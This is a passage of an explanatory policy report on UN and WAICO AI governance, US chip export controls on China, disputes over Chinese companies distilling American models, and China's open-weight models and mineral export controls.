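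At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups compare policies and discuss cooperation. Many countries presented their views at its first session in July 2026, shortly before the WAICO signing. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, but participants do not negotiate a binding text. Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and notes that governments are not discussing a treaty on AI.

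Countries had divided more openly over the panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The countries in favour included American allies in Europe and Asia, so the vote mostly showed how isolated Washington was on this question rather than a split between American and Chinese camps.

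### Why Washington objects

In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first general resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote. The Trump administration changed course. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Before the vote on the panel, an American diplomat called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

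American officials argue that the UN lacks the authority and expertise to govern AI, that international rules would slow innovation, and that authoritarian governments could use the UN to spread surveillance and control of information.

The charge of centralised control does not apply to the two existing bodies, because the panel may not prescribe policy and the meeting adopts no rules. The argument about expertise is also weak against the panel, since its purpose is to bring in scientists from outside the UN.

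The Americans have a better case if they are worried about what comes later, because scientific reports can lead to treaties. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and they signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Magliveras imagines something similar for AI, with the UN drawing on WAICO's work if it ever drafts a legal instrument. A government that does not want a treaty has some reason to resist early. But it could still decline to join one, just as each government decided for itself whether to join the climate convention, which the United States did.

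The worry about authoritarian influence also has some basis. Caster argues that China favours the parts of the UN system in which governments decide over those that give companies and campaign groups a larger role, such as the Internet Governance Forum. When China calls the UN the primary channel, it probably means the intergovernmental parts. But the United States would do little to limit Chinese influence by staying away. China can have at most two of the panel's 40 experts, and it would face one fewer critic in the Dialogue if the United States were absent.

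In Shanghai, Guterres gave the usual reply to the American position when he said that neither "a handful of countries" nor a handful of companies could govern AI and that every nation needed a say. His argument is mainly about fairness, since people everywhere live with the effects of systems that a few countries build. American officials can respond that each country is free to regulate AI at home. The disagreement is about whether national law is enough. It may be enough to regulate a school's use of a chatbot, but a government in Africa cannot use its own law to find out whether a laboratory in California or Hangzhou tested a model properly before release.

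China and the United States both appeal to sovereignty in this dispute. Kratsios opposed global governance in the name of independent nations, and Guo called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty" when discussing capacity-building. China wants the UN to discuss AI and the United States would prefer that it didn't, but neither has offered to let an international body inspect its laboratories.

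### Chips, companies and the limits of these bodies

Suppose the Kenyan health ministry wants a model that answers patients' questions in Swahili. Kenya has signed the WAICO agreement, so once the organisation is running, the ministry could ask it to train engineers and find a supplier. That supplier might well be Chinese and could adapt an open-weight model. The UN panel's reports could help the ministry understand the risks, and a Kenyan minister could raise the country's difficulties at the Global Dialogue.

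The ministry would still need compute, and none of these bodies has any to give. WAICO's platform can introduce a buyer to a seller, but apart from China, whose chips trail the best, the countries that lead in advanced chips and chipmaking machines are not members. WAICO cannot lower the price or order a company to sell to Kenya before a larger customer. It also cannot overrule export controls, so membership would not help Russia or Iran, which have both signed the agreement, if the United States refused to license chips for them.

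These bodies have no direct power over developers either. WAICO's agreement lets it coordinate, share and build consensus, but not inspect a laboratory, stop the release of a model or fine a company. Magliveras thinks it might one day adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. Even a binding decision would be addressed to governments, and would reach a company only if a government enforced it. China could enforce such a decision against DeepSeek or Moonshot. The United States is not a member, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be unaffected, except perhaps where they do business in a member country.

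WAICO could therefore do more about the safety of Chinese models than about anyone else's. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western ones, and suggests that the organisation could encourage stricter testing. Many of its members have good reason to ask for such testing, since they are likely to use Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt.

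## Why does the United States restrict China's access to AI technology, and what has that achieved?

American officials restrict China's access to AI technology mainly because they think better AI would strengthen China's armed forces and intelligence services. The restrictions have helped leave China with much less compute than the United States, but Chinese developers still release models only months behind the best American ones. They do this partly through good engineering and partly by getting American technology despite the restrictions, and nobody has yet shown how much each contributes.

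### The security argument

The argument for the restrictions starts from the premise that AI gives a military or security service a real advantage over older software. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who loaded footage of a person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked a model to judge whether that person was behaving abnormally. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that military researchers had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write 16 tools aimed at Taiwan for suppressing air defences. These cases show that military users want strong models, but they don't show how much the models helped.

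Supporters of the restrictions also argue that compute limits what a developer can do. A company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. But the argument holds only if developers cannot make up for missing chips with more efficient methods or by learning from a rival's model.

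Washington can limit China's compute because a few companies in the United States and friendly countries, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, make the best chips and the machines that produce them. The restrictions work only if those countries' governments cooperate, smugglers don't replace too much of the blocked supply, and China takes many years to build substitutes.

The weakest part of the argument for export controls is the assumption that a chip shortage among Chinese companies also limits the Chinese military. The controls mostly affect civilian developers, and a government that is short of chips can reserve some for its armed forces. Analysing camera footage with a finished model also takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a leading one. Supporters can reply that China's military relies on models from civilian companies, and that some uses, such as running thousands of AI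 agents against foreign networks, need a great deal of compute. Both points are plausible, but there is little public evidence on how much compute the Chinese military has or needs.

Finally, delaying China helps the United States only if it uses the time, for example to improve its defences, and if the controls don't harm it more than they help.

### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the controls. It began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and has expanded the rules unevenly since, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

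BIS rates AI chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, scores about 15,800. The newer B200 scores about 36,000, and the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell chips of that class to China.

American suppliers need a licence to sell chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted some older equipment since 2023. China can still buy many machines that are less advanced, so some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American rules. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), other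 Senate bills would let Congress review licences for AI chips and would have the Commerce Department track where the chips go.

US rules also cover chip factories abroad. A Chinese company could design an advanced chip and have TSMC make it under another customer's name. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip like one it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they have good grounds to think otherwise, and BIS narrowed the acceptable grounds in November 2026.

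The largest change that month concerned cloud computing. The older controls dealt mainly with where chips were sent, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. Since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Data centres that already provide such services must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

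The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. Companies operating there with American headquarters are exempt, though their suppliers must report the sales. Singaporean companies still need a licence, even though Singapore has belonged to Pax Silica since December 2025.

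American controls on AI models are much lighter. In 2026 the government briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but lifted them by 30 June. The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's category for controlling a model's trained parameters. American companies voluntarily exclude some Chinese customers. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China.

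### The H200 exception

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, as Technopolis News explained in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

This is hard to reconcile with a policy of denying China AI technology, because the H200 is better than anything China can make in large numbers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". One argument for selling there is that each Nvidia chip sold in China keeps a customer dependent on American technology and takes a sale from Huawei. Jacob Helberg of the State Department, which helped review every licence for an advanced chip, told the Kyiv Post that the administration had "struck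 the right balance", but admitted that spreading American technology creates more competition.

Few chips arrived at first, partly because Beijing had its own limits on buying foreign chips. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each company. Most of these had to stay outside the mainland, which meant Hong Kong, but it does not have enough electricity for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

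Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or more than a hundred times the new cloud rule's compute threshold. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

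Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, announced on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China. For now, Nvidia's decision has made American policy more consistent than the government had made it. But the government's approval of the sales was still in place, so a later chief executive might resume them.

### Compute and Chinese chips

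*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of the compute gap. It uses public information on 500 large AI computing systems and finds that, in early 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. This five-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide what they own. The paper also counts systems by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as China's.

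Estimates of Chinese chip production differ more. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, but he did not publish his evidence. In September 2025 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. The combined allowance for ByteDance and Tencent would equal a third of even this higher figure.

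The 910C has about four-fifths of the H200's peak speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system. This takes much more electricity for the same work, but China has plenty.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who supports the controls, combined estimates of chip output and performance in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He calculated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei's published plans include no chip better than the H200 before late 2027. McGuire's later figures are forecasts, and they probably understate China's position because they leave out other Chinese chipmakers. But they would have to be several times too low for China to match American production soon.

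### Smuggling

Smugglers have also brought a significant number of chips into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) uses news reports and other public evidence to estimate how many were smuggled in 2024. Its central estimate is 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The central estimate is more than two-thirds of Kessler's upper limit for Huawei's production in 2025. If it is about right, enforcement matters nearly as much as the rules.

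The Megaspeed case shows how hard enforcement can be. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

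If Trump is right about the reason, both smuggling and diplomacy weakened the controls. Diplomacy had probably weakened them before. Reuters reported in June that the administration had prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but left them off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, cites this as a reason to doubt that Washington will punish Chinese AI companies.

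### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combined the results of many standard tests into one index, then measured how long a Chinese model took to reach each level that an American model had reached first.

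This method covers only models that outsiders can test, and it measures the gap in time rather than in ability. A lag of seven months means a larger difference in ability when AI improves quickly than when progress is slow, so the gap in ability could widen even if the lag stays the same.

Seven months is also a short lag for a country with perhaps a fifth of its rival's compute. This may be because Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, or because the first company to reach a given level has to spend much more than those that follow. American officials increasingly give another explanation, that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation.

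### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model thousands or millions of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, so that it acquires some of the strong model's abilities. The answers are especially useful when they include the strong model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

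In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

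The White House joined in on 23 April. In a memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would list those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

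On 8 September, the US agencies for signals intelligence (NSA), cyber defence (CISA) and federal law enforcement (FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

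Anthropic's September report contains the most detailed public figures. They are much higher than those it had published in February.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, reported in February 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
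| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and information attached to the requests. Some of the request information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is reasonable evidence that people at these companies used Claude heavily and hid who they were. But Anthropic competes with the companies and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot examine its logs.

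The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a Chinese model improved. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Alibaba used Claude to help build its research tools, and Zhipu used it to clean up data it had already collected. Only some of the exchanges can have become training examples, though Anthropic's research suggests that fewer would have been enough for a significant improvement.

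The agencies did not publish enough evidence to support the word "core." They inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show effort but not how much the copied data improved the models. A direct test would compare a model trained with the copied data to the same model trained without it, and probably only the Chinese companies could run it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also noted that the published figures do not measure how much distillation matters across China's AI industry.

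The advisory contains at least one clear error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but not in the period the agencies gave. The error does not refute the whole accusation, which rests on many other examples, but it makes the agencies' unpublished evidence harder to take on trust.

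China has denied the accusations. The day after the April memo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Mao Ning rejected the September accusations and asked the United States to act on the understandings between the two presidents. Neither discussed the accounts or the figures. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai gave a fuller reply, treating the memo as the start of a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's open-source models. The commentary may be right about the motive, but it does not show that the companies did nothing wrong.

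Stopping distillation will be difficult. Uren describes a grey market in which intermediaries sell Chinese users access to American models at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. The intermediaries register accounts in bulk, get around identity checks and sometimes sell the recorded conversations to AI developers. Students, programmers and hobbyists also pay for the service, so the market would survive even if every Chinese developer stopped distilling.

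Distillation complicates the case for chip controls. Anthropic argues that it strengthens the case, because copying on this scale takes advanced chips and makes Chinese companies look less dependent on American technology than they are. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the policy institute IAPS linked the two issues as well, urging the government to deal with chips and distillation together. The point about dependence is a good one, since a company that learns from a rival's model will find it hard to overtake that rival. But if a company can close much of the gap by copying, chip controls protect less of the American lead than their supporters hoped.

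### Faster Chinese chips or a longer American lead

Critics say the controls sped up the development of China's chip industry. Before 2022, Chinese technology companies had little reason to buy a Huawei AI chip when they could get a better one from Nvidia. The controls left them with no good alternative to Huawei, and their business gave Huawei the money and feedback to improve. By August 2026, Chinese chips dominated the home market, according to James.

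This is good evidence that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips, but weaker evidence that the chips are good, because Huawei has gained its market share while its main competitor was largely absent. China had also subsidised its chip industry heavily since 2014, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

Defenders say the controls preserved the American lead, and they can point to the compute gap, Huawei's limited production and Liang's complaint about chips. But the United States already had more money, more experienced chip designers and better access to TSMC before 2022, so it would probably have led without any controls, though perhaps by less.

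Both claims can be true, because a growing Chinese chip industry may still produce far less compute than China would have bought from Nvidia. Present evidence suggests this is the most likely case, so the controls have probably reduced China's total compute so far. The main disagreement is about how long that reduction will last.

Critics of the controls would have to show that Chinese factories will eventually more than replace the lost imports, and roughly when. Evidence that Huawei is selling more chips would not be enough. They would need a credible estimate of China's total compute with and without the controls, including chips it rents or smuggles. If China's compute under the controls overtakes what it would have had without them in 2028, the controls will have gained the United States a few years but created a stronger competitor. Most American officials would accept that trade-off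 if the overtaking came in 2040 instead.

Defenders of the restrictions would have to show that the chip shortage changed what Chinese developers did, for instance by making them postpone a model or train a smaller one. The security argument would also need evidence that the Chinese military had to give up or delay something. Reports that a Chinese company wanted more chips are not enough, since every AI company wants more chips.

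The coming year should provide better evidence, because Nvidia has stopped its H200 sales and the cloud rule will soon apply to existing data centres. If the security argument is right about how much chips matter, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. However, American companies are also making their models harder to distil, so a longer lag could be due to those safeguards rather than the chip controls. A lag that stayed at about seven months would be easier to interpret and would count against the controls.

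## Does China keep its own AI technology and market open?

China is open with its AI models but much less open with most other things. Chinese developers let anyone download models that come close to the best American ones. But the government requires licences to export minerals that chipmakers need, discourages Chinese companies from buying foreign chips, keeps foreign chatbots away from the public, and made Meta give up an AI developer founded in China. Officials defend the export controls as lawful security measures. That is fair for some of them, but others follow the trade dispute with Washington too closely for security to be the whole explanation.

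### Models that anyone may download

The leading open-weight model in late 2026 is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot. It has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and had put its weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

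People outside China use these models heavily. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over a year, more than any other country's, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cites a Hugging Face report that Alibaba's Qwen models had 3 billion downloads in six months, over four times as many as Google's and Meta's open models combined.

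Downloads are a crude measure, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times. The Chinese government's preferred figure, 10 billion downloads worldwide, also needs care. State media reported that China had passed that total in July, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gave the same number in late November.

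Paid use is better evidence. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. People's Daily reported that Chinese models handled 119 trillion tokens (fragments of text) there in one week of November and had led for 29 weeks. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The weekly total is also small compared with use inside China, which People's Daily put at more than 500 trillion tokens a day.

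An open model can help another country build its own. In late 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages that it had built on Qwen. Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration at about the same time, and it did not need Beijing's permission for either step.

### Licences are getting stricter

Developers who release a model's weights can still set conditions on their use. Zhou Yixiao, writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu in August 2026, compared the licences of the main Chinese companies and found that several had begun to charge their largest commercial users.

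| Model | Licence terms in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B (a smaller model) | Apache 2.0, similarly permissive |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Free, but companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement if their total revenue exceeds $20 million a year |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Similar, with a $50 million threshold that also covers companies selling AI coding and office assistants |
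| MiniMax M3 | Separate agreement for products that earn more than $20 million a year |
| MiniMax H3 (video) | Not licensed for use in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea without special permission |

Moonshot's threshold is based on everything a company and its affiliates earn, so a large cloud provider would need an agreement before it earned anything from Kimi. Moonshot has sought up to 30 per cent of the revenue from cloud services that offer the model. The licence exempts internal use, so these terms hardly affect a hospital or university that runs Kimi on its own computers.

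MiniMax's video licence comes closest to shutting out whole countries. A company representative said it excluded the United States because of a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and MiniMax attributed the other exclusions to unsettled regulation. Companies in those places may still apply for permission. These are ordinary commercial concerns, and there is no sign that the Chinese government asked for the exclusions.

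None of the leading open-weight developers appears to have stopped releasing its best models, and Alibaba has become more open. It kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, private, but when it launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, it promised to release the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*. ByteDance, whose Doubao is among China's most popular chatbots, has generally kept its main models closed. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro but first removed hacking material from the training data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

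Commercial reasons explain much of this openness. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, noted that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of compute. A company short of compute loses little by letting others run its model, and it gains users it could not have served itself.

### Beijing can stop the releases

This openness also depends on government permission. In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the talks covered closed and open models, and that any limits might apply only to future ones. Two of its sources said officials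 worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, against China.

Such limits might resemble those that Chinese legal experts proposed in a discussion in May. Developers of basic open models would only have to notify the authorities. More advanced models would go through a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive ones private or within China.

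Beijing has not adopted this scheme. Moonshot released the weights of K3 three weeks after the Reuters story, and those of K3.1 Pro in November. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government could have prevented these releases and evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might change its mind, but that dissidents' use of open models probably would not, since the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely.

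Webster also cautions against reading too much into Xi Jinping's July speech, in which Xi encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain controllable. On that reading, the speech did not settle the balance between openness and control. A country that builds its services on Chinese models therefore cannot be sure it will get the next one.

### Controls on minerals

China's restrictions on minerals have much more legal force. A machine worth millions can depend on a few hundred grams of a metal, and China refines over 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. The most important measures stood as follows in early December 2026.

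| Measure | Announced | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice 46 of 2024, first clause | 3 December 2024 | Bans exports to US military users of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses | In force |
| Notice 46 of 2024, second clause | 3 December 2024 | Generally refuses licences to send gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightens checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
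| Notice 18 of 2025 | 4 April 2025 | Requires a licence for each export of seven rare earths and certain magnets | In force |
| Notices 55 to 58 of 2025 | 9 October 2025 | Require licences for five more rare earths, processing equipment, superhard materials, and some battery and graphite products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Notice 61 of 2025 | 9 October 2025 | Requires foreign companies to get Chinese licences for some goods that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
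| Notice 62 of 2025 | 9 October 2025 | Requires licences to export rare earth technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China suspended the October 2025 measures for a year after Xi and President Donald Trump met in South Korea. It extended the pause by two months on 9 November 2026, the day before it was due to end, as part of a wider suspension of tariffs and countermeasures during trade talks, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later the Ministry of Commerce issued a similar extension for the second clause of Notice 46.

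American buyers can therefore apply for gallium again, but approval is not guaranteed. China has required licences for gallium and germanium exports to every country since August 2023. Under its official text, Notice 46 also makes companies in other countries liable if they pass restricted Chinese goods to American buyers. Because the second clause is suspended, that liability now matters mainly for sales to the US military.

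The April 2025 licence requirements have had the clearest effect. China's exports of rare earth magnets in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford and Suzuki briefly halted some car production for lack of parts. Neither company makes weapons, and Suzuki is Japanese, so a measure introduced during a dispute with Washington also hurt a company from a third country. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the suspension never covered these requirements.

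Under Notice 62, Chinese people and companies would need a licence to help with rare earth mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling abroad, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained. This requirement would make it harder for other countries to build the alternative suppliers that the San Francisco Declaration encourages.

### How a licence rule reaches a Korean chip factory

Suppose a German company makes motors that position silicon wafers inside lithography machines, using magnets that contain Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth. The company sells the motors to a Dutch machine maker, which sells its machines to a memory chip factory in South Korea.

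Under the April 2025 rule, the Chinese magnet supplier already needs a licence to ship to Germany, and if the ministry delays it, the German company may run out of magnets. The rule places no obligations on the German and Dutch companies.

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would change this if it took effect. The German company would need a permit from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to send its motor to the Netherlands if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the motor's value. If the motor sold for €5,000 and contained €15 of dysprosium, the share would be 0.3 per cent. The company would then have to apply for the permit and give its Dutch customer a declaration stating the share and the customer's own duties.

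The finished machine might not need a permit. If it cost €200 million and contained €3,000 of dysprosium, the share would be 0.0015 per cent, far below the threshold. But the Dutch company would also have to send the Korean factory spare motors for years, and the share in each motor would again be 0.3 per cent. The ministry could therefore disrupt the factory by refusing permits for parts, even if the machine itself didn't need one.

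MOFCOM would decide on a permit case by case if the parts were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment that produces them, or for research on AI with potential military uses. It would normally refuse a permit if the customer were a military user, on its control lists, or at least half owned by a company on those lists. None of these rules would apply if the Dutch company sent the motor to China, because the notice covers only exports to other places.

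China could enforce this by cutting off a company's supply of magnets, though it could not send inspectors to the Netherlands. ASML took the threat seriously. In October 2025 it was lobbying Dutch and American officials for alternatives, according to a source familiar with the company cited by Geopolitechs, a newsletter that follows Chinese technology law.

China suspended Notice 61 on 7 November 2025, before the parts about foreign-made goods were due to start. Only its rule on re-exporting Chinese-made items had taken effect, and it was in force for about a month. Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths* now lists 11 January 2027 as the start date, so the German company has a few weeks to stock up on magnets, unless China delays the start again.

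### Pressure against foreign chips

Beijing's limits on foreign chips are harder to document than its mineral controls because officials have mostly given instructions privately. An exception came in May 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, used a cybersecurity review to stop operators of important infrastructure from buying from the American memory chip maker Micron.

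The regulator first summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American controls. Nvidia denied that its chips had "back doors". In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

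The government has not published a general ban, and ByteDance and Tencent received H200 chips in August 2026. But when an instruction is unpublished, a foreign supplier cannot challenge it in court or know what would satisfy the regulator.

The policy has helped Chinese suppliers find customers and gain experience. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, according to Xinhua's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). American controls also pushed Chinese companies toward Chinese chips, so it is impossible to say how much of the progress Beijing's own pressure caused. Still, it is odd for Beijing to complain that it cannot buy American chips while telling Chinese companies not to buy them.

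### Foreign models and the approval rule

China's generative AI rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public in mainland China a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules apply to both Chinese and foreign companies, and the internet regulator can have a service based abroad blocked if it breaks them.

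The regulator has registered hundreds of services, but apparently none that runs on a model from a leading American developer. Apple, for example, turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones it sells in China. In February 2024 a national standards committee told companies to build public services only on models registered with the authorities, which ruled out Meta's Llama even though anyone could download it.

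These rules restrict services to the public, so a Chinese laboratory may still study a foreign open-weight model or use it internally. American companies also restrict access. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and Anthropic does not sell there, so Chinese users would probably still have no official way to use Claude if Beijing dropped the approval rule. But China's content requirements alone would keep out most foreign chatbots in their present form.

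### Data, staff and companies

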